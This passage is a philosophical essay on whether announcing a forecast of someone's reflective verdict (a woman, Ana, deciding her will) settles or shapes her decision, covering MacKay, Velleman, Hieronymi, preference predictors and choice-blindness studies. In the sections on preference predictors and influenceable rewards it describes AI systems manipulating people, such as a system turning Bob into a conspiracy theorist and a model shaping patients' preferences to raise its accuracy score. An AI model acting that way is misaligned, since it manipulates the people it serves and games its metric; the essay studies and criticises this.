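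Suppose the Ana who follows forecasts knows this about herself. Her sister can tell her that she will choose whichever she expects to choose, the charity or her family. No further fact about her psychology will help her choose between them. To decide, Ana has to ask whether the charity needs the money more than her children do, rather than what she will do. Hampshire (1967) defends a general version of this thought in *Freedom of Mind*. He argues that however much scientists learn about the causes of a man's beliefs and aims, what the man believes and aims at "will remain up to him to decide in the light of argument".

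People who hold this view can accept that the original Ana has a 0.55 chance of endorsing the bequest if nobody tells her anything. An estimate of how she will decide, however good, is not her decision, just as a bill with a 55 per cent chance of passing has not yet passed.

### MacKay's argument from the brain

Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, tried to prove something similar. He wanted to show that people's choices would be real even if their brains were machines. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a "super-scientist" who can see everything in someone's brain and calculate what that person is about to decide.

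1. A person's beliefs are embodied in the brain, so coming to believe something changes the brain.
2. The scientist's description fits a brain that does not yet contain a belief in that description.
3. If the person came to believe the description, it would therefore be out of date.
4. The truth is something that anyone would be right to believe.
5. The person would be wrong to believe this description, so it is not simply "the truth", even though the scientist is right to believe it while keeping it secret.

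MacKay calls such a description "logically indeterminate" for the person it describes. He accepts that the scientist could sometimes correct for the effect of sharing it. If reading the description would make someone breathe faster, the scientist could work out the faster rate and write that down instead. MacKay thinks this can't work for the part of the brain that will store the description, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading the description produces.

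The scientist might still find a forecast that comes true because the person believes it. MacKay's answer, as described by Coghill (2023) in *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science*, is that the person would be right to believe such a forecast but would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, since disbelieving it would make it false. For MacKay, a forecast has an unconditional claim to the person's assent only if they would be correct to believe it and incorrect to disbelieve it. MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, says that the dates of future eclipses meet this test, because anyone who accepts the astronomers' data and theory is committed to the dates, whether they like it or not.

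### Ana and MacKay's two questions

Ana's eight possible patterns of response form four pairs, and we can ask MacKay's questions about each. The answers depend on what disbelieving a forecast involves. If Ana disbelieves a forecast that she will choose the charity, she might expect to choose the family instead, or she might decide as if she had heard no forecast.

| How Ana responds | Verdict with an unconditional claim if disbelieving means expecting the other verdict | Verdict with an unconditional claim if disbelieving means carrying on as before |
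|---|---|---|
| Reaches one verdict whatever she hears | That verdict | That verdict |
| Any forecast tips her to the other verdict | The verdict she tips to | None |
| Follows forecasts | None | The verdict she would reach if told nothing |
| Defies forecasts | None | None |

On the first reading of disbelief, MacKay's conclusion holds both when Ana follows forecasts and when she defies them. If she follows them, she would be right to believe either forecast but also right to disbelieve it, and if she defies them, she would be wrong to believe either.

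The argument seems to fail when Ana would choose the charity whatever she heard. She would be right to believe a forecast that she will choose it and wrong to disbelieve it, as with a forecast of an eclipse. Coghill gives the example of his breakfast at a hotel. Anyone who could read his brain beforehand would predict a full English without beans. If they told him, he would believe them, and they would be right, because he never has beans. The result is stranger when hearing any forecast would make Ana switch from the charity to the family. She would then be right to believe a forecast that she will choose the family and wrong to disbelieve it, although she would have chosen the charity if her sister had told her nothing.

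The second reading is worse for MacKay. Suppose Ana follows forecasts but would choose the charity if told nothing. If her sister predicts the charity, Ana will choose it whether she believes the forecast or dismisses it, so she would be right to believe it and wrong not to. MacKay's own test then picks out the conclusion she would reach if told nothing. On this reading, the claim that nothing is settled holds only if Ana defies forecasts, or if any forecast, whatever it predicts, would switch her to the other verdict.

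The philosopher William Hasker suggested, as a counterexample to MacKay, a prediction that says, among other things, that the person will believe it. MacKay replied that disbelieving the prediction would still, as a matter of logic, make it false, even if the person was certain to believe it. Hasker objected that no prediction could then pass the test.

That reply doesn't help with Ana's will, because her sister can predict the will without mentioning what Ana believes. A complete description of Ana's brain has to include whether she believes the description, but the prediction "Ana will leave most of her estate to charity" doesn't, and it could be true of many different brains. MacKay's premises may show that Ana can't accept a complete and current description of her own brain, but nothing about her verdict follows from them unless believing the forecast would change that verdict.

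Coghill also quotes MacKay as accepting that distant observers may be correct to believe a prediction of someone's choice, as long as they keep it secret. So even on MacKay's account, an undisclosed prediction can be right or wrong.

### Whether MacKay's argument rests on a fallacy

Coghill's main objection is that MacKay confuses two claims about necessity. Let B be the state of a person's brain and A the action that the laws of nature connect with it. One claim is "necessarily, if B then A". The other is "if B, then A is necessary", which is much stronger. Confusing them is known as the modal fallacy. For example, a widow must have been married at some time, but it doesn't follow that she had to marry.

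MacKay treats the action, A, as inevitable for the scientist but not for the person. Coghill finds no support for this contrast in either the claim that A will follow if the brain is in state B or the claim that A is necessary in itself. Everyone should accept the first, including the person, who can accept it as a general truth without knowing whether her brain is in state B. Nobody has to accept the second, including the scientist, because A depends on B.

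Coghill's repair compares two situations. In one, the scientist says nothing, the person's brain is in state B, and A follows. In the other, the scientist tells the person, and the person's brain is then no longer in state B. The law connecting B with A therefore no longer implies anything about what happens next. Coghill concludes that the person could then do A or not do it, so the future is open.

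That conclusion is doubtful, because the argument assumes a deterministic brain. Hearing the forecast puts Ana's brain into a new state, and the laws connect that state to an action too. Her pattern of responses already specifies what she does after each announcement, so a sister who knows the pattern knows what Ana will do. The repaired argument shows that the original forecast may no longer apply once Ana hears it, but not that her action is unsettled.

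### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman holds that people want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them a reason to do what they expect. His argument does not depend on anyone reading a brain. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains it with the example of Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. If she has some wish to do each, believing that she will stay up may be enough to make her stay up, and believing that she will go to bed may be enough to make her go to bed.

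Velleman holds that an intention is a belief of this kind, one that makes itself true and that the person knows will do so. Tamsin can therefore affirm either of two incompatible statements about her evening "without risk of being wrong", which Velleman calls epistemic freedom. She would have this freedom even if she had conclusive evidence that she would go to bed, because she would still be correct if she came to believe that she would stay up.

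The Ana who follows forecasts fits this account well, except that she can now make the announcement to herself. The Ana who would choose the charity whatever she expected doesn't fit, because she can't make "I'll leave it to the family" true by believing it and so has no epistemic freedom about her will. Fernandes notes that on Velleman's account people can't decide on actions they are already strongly motivated to take, and that Velleman accepts this. This is awkward because someone wholeheartedly committed to a charity seems to have made up her mind more firmly than anyone.

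Fernandes raises a problem that matters more for Ana. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, she trusts him, and the belief leads her to go. The belief made itself true, so she had the same epistemic freedom over it, although she only took her partner's word. Epistemic freedom alone therefore can't distinguish an Ana who decides to give from one who gives because her sister said she would. Velleman could add that a decision must come from a person's own desires, but then those desires, rather than her freedom to believe either statement, would explain why the choice is hers.

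### Whether Ana may believe whichever she likes

Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, argues that Velleman confuses two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. A person usually achieves both together, but when a belief makes itself true, she can achieve the first without the second. Ana knows that she will be right if she comes to believe she will choose the charity, and also if she comes to believe she will choose the family. But this gives her no grounds for thinking that she will choose the charity. If believing means working out which statement is true, she has not yet done that.

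Fernandes makes a similar point with the example of Carlo, a child who has noticed that he gets whatever he expects for Christmas, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Carlo may know that if he expected a toy bear, he would be right to expect it. That doesn't justify him in expecting a bear now, because the same reasoning would support expecting any other reasonable toy.

Some philosophers still defend such beliefs. Antill cites Raleigh, who is willing to judge beliefs by whether they lead to true belief. By that standard, either belief about the will would be acceptable. Antill replies that the standard has unwelcome results in other cases. Applying it to only one belief at a time avoids some of these results, but its defenders then have to explain why they would limit it that way.

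Probably the best defence is Reaber's probabilistic argument in *Rational Feedback*. Suppose the number p on Ana's curve is her confidence that she will endorse the bequest. If she is 0.55 confident and knows her curve, she knows that number is slightly wrong. Only the three fixed points avoid this, and her evidence may not favour any of them. Reaber argues that if staying at 0.55 would be irrational, it would be odd for the rules of rational belief to forbid her to move to a fixed point. Such a ban would also have no clear purpose, since her new belief would be as accurate as the situation allows.

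Reaber considers whether Ana could use accuracy to choose her confidence. When confidence and chance are both p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). For Ana this is 0.24 at 0.6 but 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. By this measure 0.6 is the worst of the three, and 0.1 and 0.9, which point to opposite wills, tie exactly. Reaber also finds it implausible that rationality requires extreme fixed points, and suspects that there is no informative rational rule for choosing among fixed points.

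One of Reaber's examples shows what could fill the gap. The king of Mars has captured you and made you his adviser. Every morning you read a prisoner's case history. The king then finds out how confident you are that the prisoner will die and arranges for the execution to happen with exactly that probability, so any level of confidence is accurate. At first you might try to forecast what will happen, but Reaber suggests that after many days you might come to think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate. You can use the case history to make that decision, though it gave you no basis for a forecast.

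The fourth answer can still be correct even if Antill is right. Antill's criticism counts against the idea that a decision is a belief the person may adopt by choice. If the criticism is right, Ana doesn't have enough evidence to believe either forecast, which is a good reason for her to treat the will as something to decide. She then needs an account of deciding that doesn't reduce it to belief.

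### Knowing what you will decide

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates two questions. Before a match, you can ask whether you will lose, and answer by considering how good your opponent is. You can also ask whether to lose, and answer by considering what you would gain by losing. Both answers could lead you to expect the same outcome, but for different kinds of reasons. In Ana's case, her sister's record as a forecaster is relevant to whether Ana will give, while the charity's work is relevant to whether to give.

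Hieronymi argues that a prediction, however certain, is not a decision. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you, truthfully, that they will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You may be certain that you will walk, but to walk intentionally you still have to decide to, and you will do so for reasons such as the pleasure of a walk.

This supports the fourth answer up to a point. Ana's sister can't make Ana's decision for her by forecasting it. But Hieronymi also argues that you can be certain of a decision before you make it. In one of her cases, a close friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust the friend and believe the forecast, but you don't yet see your reasons clearly and haven't decided. As your reasons become clearer, you may even grow more confident in the forecast.

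If that is possible, the claim that nothing is settled until the person decides is too strong. Hieronymi distinguishes whether an outcome is certain from whether it is up to you. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness whatever they do, so the outcome is uncertain but not up to them. The adoption is certain but still up to you, because it will happen only through your decision. Ana's future may be just as predictable, but whether she endorses the gift remains unsettled because she hasn't yet endorsed anything.

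The adoption case also differs from one in which Ana merely follows forecasts. The friend expects you to be moved by reasons that exist whether or not the friend mentions them. If Ana asks her sister, "Why will I choose the charity?", and the honest answer is "because I'm about to tell you so", she learns nothing about her reasons from the forecast. She would do better to go back to asking whether to give.

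### Using a forecast without hiding behind it

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, examines when predictions about yourself may count in a decision. White argues, following Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, that predictions about the choice you are now making should not count. If you are wondering whether to get up, the judgment that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to do either. By this argument, Ana shouldn't treat a 0.9 chance that she will give as a point in the charity's favour.

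Predictions about what you will do later are different. White's example is someone who would like to call their mother on Mother's Day but knows from experience that they will end up saying something cruel, so it may be best not to call. If Ana expects to cut her son out of her will after their next quarrel, she may likewise reasonably put some of the money in a trust now.

White limits how people may use such predictions. In an example of his that Hieronymi discusses, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and has just heard one from a friend. Pierre reasons that he will let it out eventually, so he may as well tell it now and enjoy the attention. White objects that Pierre is profiting from a fault he ought to be resisting. In another version, Pierre tells the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do much more harm, and that may be acceptable.

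A forecast of 0.1 could tempt Ana in the same way that Pierre was tempted. She may think that she ought to give, hear that she is unlikely to, and decide to spend the money on herself. If she then says that the forecast settled the matter, she is close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, because she is pretending that she didn't make the decision.

### No idealised self has the last word

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them, usually one with full information, would value. Reflective endorsement is a related but more modest idea. Some people who are drawn to the first view have nevertheless concluded that no idealised self can be the final authority.

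Defenders of this view start with the difficulty of saying which changes to a person count as improvements. A novel might contain no false statements but turn nearly every reader into an egoist. Ana, who is generous, could regard reading it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Being fully informed seems to include having read the novel, so somebody must decide whether reading it would make Ana wiser or damage her.

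Present Ana might choose the process of reflection she trusts most, but she may be as torn about this as she is about the will. Leaving the choice to an idealised Ana is circular, since nobody can say who the idealised Ana is until they have chosen a process. Her approval of the process that produced her wouldn't be enough to justify it, because effective brainwashing would also make her approve of having been brainwashed.

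Even an agreed process of reflection could leave the central question open. Suppose Ana should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. Then she should do whatever she would do in her present position. She has no wiser self left to copy, so she has to make the choice herself.

On this view, idealised selves are advisers. Ana can listen to them and still overrule them, even if they all agree. If she learned that every route she now trusts would make her cruel, she could refuse to become that person. Her choices about whom to trust and what to read also help shape who she is, long before she makes the final decision about the will.

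Ana can still make ordinary mistakes under this argument, so her decisions, including one she makes in ten seconds, aren't automatically correct. If the charity turns out to be a fraud, she has failed by her own standards, just as Yudkowsky's Fred fails when he picks the box without the diamond. Her advisers may also agree on a good deal, for instance that she shouldn't burn the money. Her decision settles the answer only where information and argument leave more than one verdict open.

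A harder worry is that a choice looks like a coin toss if no further standard determines whether it is right. Defenders reply that people toss coins when they don't care about the outcome, whereas Ana cares very much. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes one of her choices better than the other, and nobody who holds this view seems to have a complete explanation.

### When the person cannot decide

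Treatment sometimes can't wait until an unconscious patient is able to decide. If nothing is settled until she decides, relatives who ask what she would have wanted seem to be asking a question without an answer, and they may feel free to do as they like. Ana's family would be in the same position if she had a stroke in the second month, as would anyone who must act for someone they have not yet been able to ask.

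The best reply is that the patient won't hear any forecast, so no prediction can come true because she believes it. That removes the main reason for saying that there is nothing to predict. Her relatives can ask what she would have decided if she had heard no forecast, and their answer can be right or wrong. But they can't obtain her endorsement. Evidence that she would probably have refused the operation doesn't amount to a refusal. Relatives who rely on it are making the decision themselves and should be ready to defend it as their own.

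They may also have her past decisions to guide them. A patient who refused blood transfusions for thirty years settled something about herself each time, and a defender of this view can give those refusals more weight than a forecast based on people like her. If Ana had given to the same charity every month since she was twenty, her family would know more about her than they could learn from the figure of 0.55. When someone is merely hard to reach, a defender would advise waiting if possible and otherwise doing what she can most easily undo.

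This reply limits the practical guidance the view can give about people who cannot decide for themselves. For a patient who will never wake, nearly all of that guidance has to come from a conclusion the patient reached but never announced. A baby has never decided anything of this kind, so guidance has to come from some other standard, such as the child's welfare.

The views still differ if the patient recovers. Suppose her relatives refused an operation on her behalf because they were confident that she would have refused it, and she wakes and asks for it. Someone who equates her view with the conclusion she would have reached without being told the forecast must ask whether the forecast was wrong or whether something has since changed her mind. On the fourth view, she can accept that the forecast was accurate and still say that she had not decided until now.

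## Does being told count as information or as interference?

In one version of the earlier case, Ana would choose the charity if she heard no forecast but her family if she heard any forecast. If the forecast only distorted her judgment, the conclusion she would have reached without it is the better guide to what she endorses. If it gave her something worth considering, ignoring its effect leaves out part of good reflection. Even someone who thinks nothing is settled until Ana decides should care about the difference, because Ana may want to take back a decision that rests on a distortion.

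Ana's response function can't settle this, because it doesn't show why the forecast influenced her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Most people would object to that, but the same numbers could also describe other cases, including some where the influence looks desirable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right standard for judging it.

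### Why a forecast might move Ana

Ana may take the forecast as evidence that good arguments exist. If her sister predicts that Ana will choose the charity, Ana can infer that she will come across an argument for it that convinces her, and she can look for that argument.

The strength of this evidence depends on how Ana's sister picked the forecast. Suppose Ana thinks the better arguments are equally likely to favour the charity or the family. If her sister reports what Ana would conclude without hearing a forecast, she might say "charity" 80 per cent of the time when the arguments favour the charity and 20 per cent of the time when they favour the family. Hearing "charity" should then raise Ana's confidence that the arguments favour the charity from 50 to 80 per cent. But suppose either forecast would come true once announced, and her sister tossed a coin to choose one. The forecast would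 accurately predict what Ana will do but give her no evidence about the arguments, so her confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

Ana may instead trust the forecast without asking for the arguments, as she would trust advice from a better-informed version of herself. People often sensibly defer to doctors in this way. But hearing the forecast may keep Ana from becoming better informed. If she stops reading about the charity in the first week because she thinks she knows the answer, a forecast that accounts for this describes the view of someone who stopped that early. She has more reason to defer to a forecast of what she would conclude after months of thinking without hearing a forecast.

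Ana may also give because she wants to be consistent. After being told that she will give, she mentions the gift to a friend and asks the charity for a brochure, and by the second month she would feel fickle if she backed out. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Ana's preference, at 0.55, is weak. She may learn something from the brochure, but her wish not to seem fickle has no bearing on whether the charity deserves the money.

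Conformity is more likely if the forecast rests on data about other people. An app might tell Ana that most people like her leave everything to their children, and she might conclude that decent parents do this. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, counts messages saying that other people already obey a law as "nudges", which change what people do without changing their options. Other people's choices can be good evidence of a restaurant's quality, as when locals avoid it, but they are weaker evidence of what Ana values.

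Ana may also leave the money to her family just to prove her sister wrong. If she would defy any prediction, she has learned nothing from the content of this one. But her irritation can still be informative. If she is annoyed by the prediction that she will give in to her children, she may realise that she has been doing so for years and would like to stop.

Finally, the forecast can change Ana's circumstances if other people hear it. *Predicting and Preferring* (Sharadin 2023) gives the example of a hedge fund that publicly bets against a share because its model predicts a fall. Other investors may lose confidence and sell, or an online crowd may buy the share and push the price up. Similarly, if Ana's son hears that the family will inherit and takes out a large mortgage, she has a new and good reason to leave the family the money. Her situation is no longer the one she set out to consider,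 though nothing has distorted her thinking. If the charity had heard the opposite forecast and started building a clinic, she would have had a new reason to give to the charity.

### Changing a preference to make a prediction accurate

Sharadin is mainly concerned with models that predict the treatment preferences of patients who can't state them. An inaccurate prediction can be corrected by changing either the prediction or the world. For example, emitting enough carbon would make a climate model's forecast of extreme warming come true. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't favour either method. A model that predicts people's preferences may change them if people hear its predictions, whereas a weather model can't make it rain.

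Sharadin argues that simply being told you prefer something makes you somewhat more likely to prefer it. Music and video recommendation systems have a similar effect. Users see more of what the system predicts they will like, and people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, even if they learn nothing new about them.

Some changes of this kind are unobjectionable, as when someone moves to Mexico City and comes to like coriander. Doctors may also try to change a patient's mind when enough is at stake, such as by persuading a Christian Scientist to accept a blood transfusion. But Sharadin also imagines a doctor whose model, Happy Patient, has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The treatments are equally effective, and the patient says she wants surgery. The doctor then shows her statistics about deaths in surgery and gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because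 her answer lowers the model's accuracy score. Raising the score does not benefit the patient, so it cannot justify this pressure.

Sharadin concludes that it is wrong to shape a patient's preferences to make a prediction accurate, but that shifting them as a side effect need not be. Forbidding every shift would be too strict, since any prediction that people use will probably have some influence. Hospitals can make sure that doctors gain nothing from a model's accuracy. But Sharadin knows of no way to show that a machine-learning model has no incentive to shape preferences, and thinks review boards should block trials involving patients until researchers find one. In a 2024 commentary, *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin adds that a model could improve its score by giving people preferences that are easier to predict.

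This argument is awkward for anyone who wants Ana's sister to announce a self-consistent conclusion. On Ana's original curve, announcing 0.55 produces an error of just over one percentage point. Announcing 0.1 removes the error but leaves Ana 45 points less likely to give than if her sister had said nothing. If her sister knows the curve and chooses 0.1 purely for accuracy, she is changing Ana's mind to remove a tiny error, much as the doctor tried to do, though she may think she is only fitting the forecast to Ana.

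However, Sharadin's distinction is about the predictor's conduct, so we can't use it to determine which conclusion is Ana's own. Suppose Ana hears 0.9 either from an app whose makers want to protect its accuracy record or from her sister, who says it in good faith. If she trusts them equally, she reaches the same conclusion for the same reasons. Only the app's makers have done something wrong, but in both cases we have to ask whether the conclusion reflects her values.

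### What defenders of preference predictors can reply

An unconscious patient can't hear a forecast, so Sharadin's argument applies best when a prediction reaches patients while they can still respond to it. This could easily happen if the personalised predictor were used to fill in an advance directive, a document in which people record their wishes for future treatment. The person would approve or edit the predictor's answers while still able to decide. Earp and colleagues, who proposed the predictor, welcome this suggestion in their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

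A pre-filled form is a default, and people often leave defaults alone. Koralus points out that some employees stay in a pension plan only because they never looked at the opt-out form. Earp and colleagues cite an early prototype that predicted preferences with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy. Suppose a predictor fills in 100 answers for a patient and gets 70 right. If she corrects 20 of the wrong answers and leaves the other ten, the signed form will match 80 of the 100 predictions. The score would be the same whether she was persuaded by those ten suggestions or did not read them properly.

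Earp and colleagues respond to Sharadin's objection that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a language model's answer, but not to the objection about shaping preferences. Some of their other replies are relevant to it, though. They would test a predictor on people who can still make their own decisions, by asking them about hypothetical treatments and comparing their answers with the predictions. If people answer before they see any prediction, influencing them can't improve the predictor's score.

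They also want the predictor to aim at a patient's deeper values instead of the choice the patient would actually make. For example, someone who refuses intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles may still want the treatment to work. By this standard, changing a patient's answer counts as success only if the new answer fits the patient's values better. But researchers would have to learn about those values largely from what patients say, which a forecast can also change.

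The defenders would make the predictor optional and start with small studies that record whether people feel pressure to defer to it. Relatives probably face the most pressure, because they hear the prediction when the patient can't. A daughter who was unsure what her mother wanted may come to remember her mother as having wanted whatever it predicted.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) proposes another design, a program that searches a patient's messages and records for relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date, source and context, instead of announcing a verdict. Relatives who can read such statements don't need a prediction. When there are none, a language model trained on the patient's writing will fall back on patterns from other people while still sounding like the patient.

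Ana's sister could do something similar by showing Ana an old letter she wrote explaining why the charity mattered to her. Her sister would still influence her by choosing which letters to show. But Ana can judge whether she still agrees with a letter and ask what her sister left out, which is much harder with the number 0.9. Koralus would go further and have AI systems ask people questions that help them investigate for themselves. Ana's sister might ask Ana what she would need to learn about the charity to change her mind.

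### Asking the earlier Ana and the later Ana

Since Ana can't avoid all influence, she needs a way to tell which changes of mind to accept. She could ask whether she would have approved of the change beforehand, or whether she approves of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They use θ for a person's state of mind, including anything that affects how the person rates what happens, and R_θ for the ratings the person gives in that state. An AI system that serves the person over many steps can add up these ratings, but its designers must decide which θ to use.

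Bob rates each showing of conspiracy content at −100 before he becomes a conspiracy theorist and at +100 afterwards. If the system uses his ratings at the start, it should never show him any. If it uses his rating at each moment, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three, so influencing him gives a positive total from the third showing on. If it uses his final ratings, a single showing already scores +100, because Bob approves of it afterwards.

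Relying on the earlier self also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his ratings, it will act to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". They also adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

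A simpler objection in Ana's case is that she set aside several months because she didn't trust her first opinion, so letting it overrule everything she learns would defeat the purpose. She could instead agree in advance to hear her sister's forecast, but that agreement would apply to a forecast of 0.1 as well as one of 0.9.

One of Kanwal and Tran's five limits on how AI systems may change people's preferences is "reflective endorsement", or approval by the later self. The system may follow a course of action only if the person's dissatisfaction with everything that happens up to a final time, judged by their preferences at that time, stays within a set tolerance. This includes the system's actions and the changes in the person. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would by then prefer some readily available alternative. The limit allows experiences that people resist at first and are later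 glad of, such as learning to swim.

The problem arises when two conclusions are self-consistent. Suppose Ana would choose the charity if told nothing, but follows any forecast she hears. She also rates the two possible wills out of ten.

| Ana's state of mind | Will favouring the charity | Will favouring the family |
|---|---|---|
| Before she reflects | 6 | 5 |
| After reflecting in silence | 7 | 4 |
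| After hearing "charity" and reflecting | 9 | 2 |
| After hearing "family" and reflecting | 2 | 9 |

Whether her sister says "charity" or "family", Ana rates the will she then makes at 9 and the alternative at 2. She has nothing to regret in either case, so both conclusions pass the test, however small the tolerance. A system that tried to maximise her final rating would always announce a forecast, because without one she would rate her will at only 7. It would have no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

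These results don't depend much on the numbers. As long as Ana approves of her conclusion when she reaches it, every self-consistent conclusion passes.

### Tests that can separate the two conclusions

Other objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare do separate the charity from the family in this example.

| Test | After hearing "charity" | After hearing "family" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers the result by her final ratings | Passes, 9 to 2 | Passes, 9 to 2 |
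| She prefers it by her ratings before reflecting | Passes, 6 to 5 | Fails, 5 to 6 |
| She prefers it by the ratings she would have had in silence | Passes, 7 to 4 | Fails, 4 to 7 |
| Every version of Ana rates it at least as high as the result of silence | Passes | Fails |

The ratings Ana would have had in silence pick out the charity, but only by using her unannounced conclusion as the standard. The requirement that no version of Ana be worse off than under silence uses the same standard. It permits only the will she would have made in silence, so if she would have chosen the family, it rules out the will favouring the charity. Carroll and colleagues combine this requirement with a rule for choosing the best of the permitted options, and find that the requirement often permits only inaction. Anyone who thinks a forecast can improve Ana's judgment will find it too cautious.

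Kanwal and Tran's limit on total influence compares a person's expected preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. On Ana's original curve, announcing 0.9 shifts her by 0.35 from her unannounced 0.55, and announcing 0.1 shifts her by 0.45. A limit of 0.4 would permit announcing 0.9 but not 0.1. A limit of 0.3 would forbid both, and one of 0.5 would permit both.

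Kanwal and Tran leave open how large the limit should be and which baseline to use. For an educational system, they suggest the right baseline may be a human tutor. For Ana, it might be an ordinary conversation with her solicitor, which could change her views considerably by itself.

Their limit on factual error seems more useful, because it doesn't have to treat silence as the ideal. It requires that the beliefs behind a person's preferences not become less accurate on average. Ana's belief in the forecast meets this requirement, since whichever forecast she hears comes true. But suppose that when she hears "family", she wrongly assumes that her sister has discovered a fraud at the charity. The conclusion she reaches then rests on a false belief, while the one she reaches on hearing "charity" may not.

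Two further limits could sometimes help. One restricts conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. If Ana has always thought of herself as generous, leaving the charity nothing may create such a conflict. The other favours keeping options open when a person's preferences are uncertain, which would support a will that she can easily change.

Ana could also ask whether she still approves of a change after learning what caused it. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar when they consider letting people rate both outcomes and changes in their own preferences. If a forecast of "family" led Ana to visit her son and she found him in debt, she would probably be glad to learn that the forecast had prompted the visit. If she changed her mind because an app told her what most parents do, she might be embarrassed and reconsider.

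This is probably the best of the three kinds of approval because it takes the reasons for the change into account, but it isn't decisive. If Ana is contrary, she might abandon a good conclusion just because someone helped her reach it. Bob could learn exactly how the system changed him and still approve, as a victim of brainwashing might.

A more direct check is to give Ana the facts without the forecast. If her son's debts changed her mind, knowing about them should be enough to change it without the forecast. If she would choose the charity only because someone predicted it, there is less reason to consider that conclusion her own. A predictor who can forecast her conclusion may also be able to forecast what she would conclude from the facts alone.

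Both conclusions may still pass. If Ana hears "charity", she might visit its clinic and be moved by what she sees. If she hears "family", she might visit her son and learn about his debts. Either way she learns something true and is glad the forecast led her to it, but she has seen only half of the evidence. Her sister should therefore send her to both places. If Ana then makes the same will whichever forecast she hears, only one self-consistent conclusion is left. If she still follows the forecast after seeing everything, no further fact about the charity or her son will show which conclusion is hers.

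## What experiments show about telling people their predicted views

If Ana still follows the forecast after visiting both the clinic and her son, she has two self-consistent conclusions. Only experiments can show how many real people are like her. Researchers could recruit people who face the same undecided question and randomly assign them to hear a forecast of A, a forecast of B or no forecast. Everyone would then get the same arguments and several weeks to think. Random assignment would make the groups alike, so if most people in each forecast group reached the conclusion they had heard predicted, both forecasts would tend to come true for the same kind of person.

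Nobody seems to have tested whether telling people what they are predicted to endorse after reflection changes what they endorse. Psychologists and economists have studied parts of this question in people who were given a false account of their own opinions, people who predicted their own behaviour, and people who thought a machine had predicted them. Most of these studies measured quick judgments.

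### What group averages can show

Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who hear "charity" choose the charity, and 60 per cent of those who hear "family" choose the family. At least two different kinds of population would produce these figures. In one, most people have a fixed verdict and a fifth follow whatever forecast they hear. In the other, everyone responds like the less impressionable Ana, whose probability of giving to the charity is 0.4 + 0.2p after a forecast of p. A flat forecast of "charity" (p = 1) gives everyone a probability of 0.6, and a flat forecast of "family" (p = 0) gives everyone a probability of 0.4. The only self-consistent forecast for this population is 0.5.

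| Population | Choose the charity after hearing "charity" | Choose the family after hearing "family" | Have more than one self-consistent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% always choose the charity, 40% always choose the family, 20% follow the forecast | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone's probability shifts a little | 60% | 60% | Nobody |

Averages like these therefore can't prove that any one person has two self-consistent conclusions. Testing the same person twice doesn't solve this, because she will remember the first forecast when she hears the second.

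Comparing averages can also miss effects that cancel out. If each person's verdict depends only on the forecast, the difference between the two groups in the share choosing the charity equals the share of people who follow forecasts minus the share who defy them. A difference of zero could therefore mean that forecasts affect no one, or that as many people defy them as follow them.

The size of the gap can still put a limit on how far apart self-consistent forecasts are. Suppose everyone responds alike, and a higher forecast never makes anyone less likely to give. If raising the forecast from 0 to 100 per cent raises the chance of giving by only ten percentage points, all the self-consistent forecasts must lie within ten points of one another, so they could not be as far apart as Ana's 0.1 and 0.9.

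### False reports of people's own opinions

Choice blindness is failing to notice that someone has swapped your choice for one you rejected. In the first experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

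Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used the same trick on political opinions. Participants at Lund University rated 12 policy statements on a tablet, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The tablet then secretly moved two of each participant's answers across the middle of the scale, and an experimenter went through those two and two unaltered answers with the participant. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also explained their reasons. Participants in both groups could change any answer by pressing a button. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

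| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 140 | 232 |
| Reversals that participants corrected | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Accepted reversals: new rating on the reversed side, minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| Accepted reversals: new rating on the reversed side, a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers: new rating on the opposite side, a week later | 12% | 17% |

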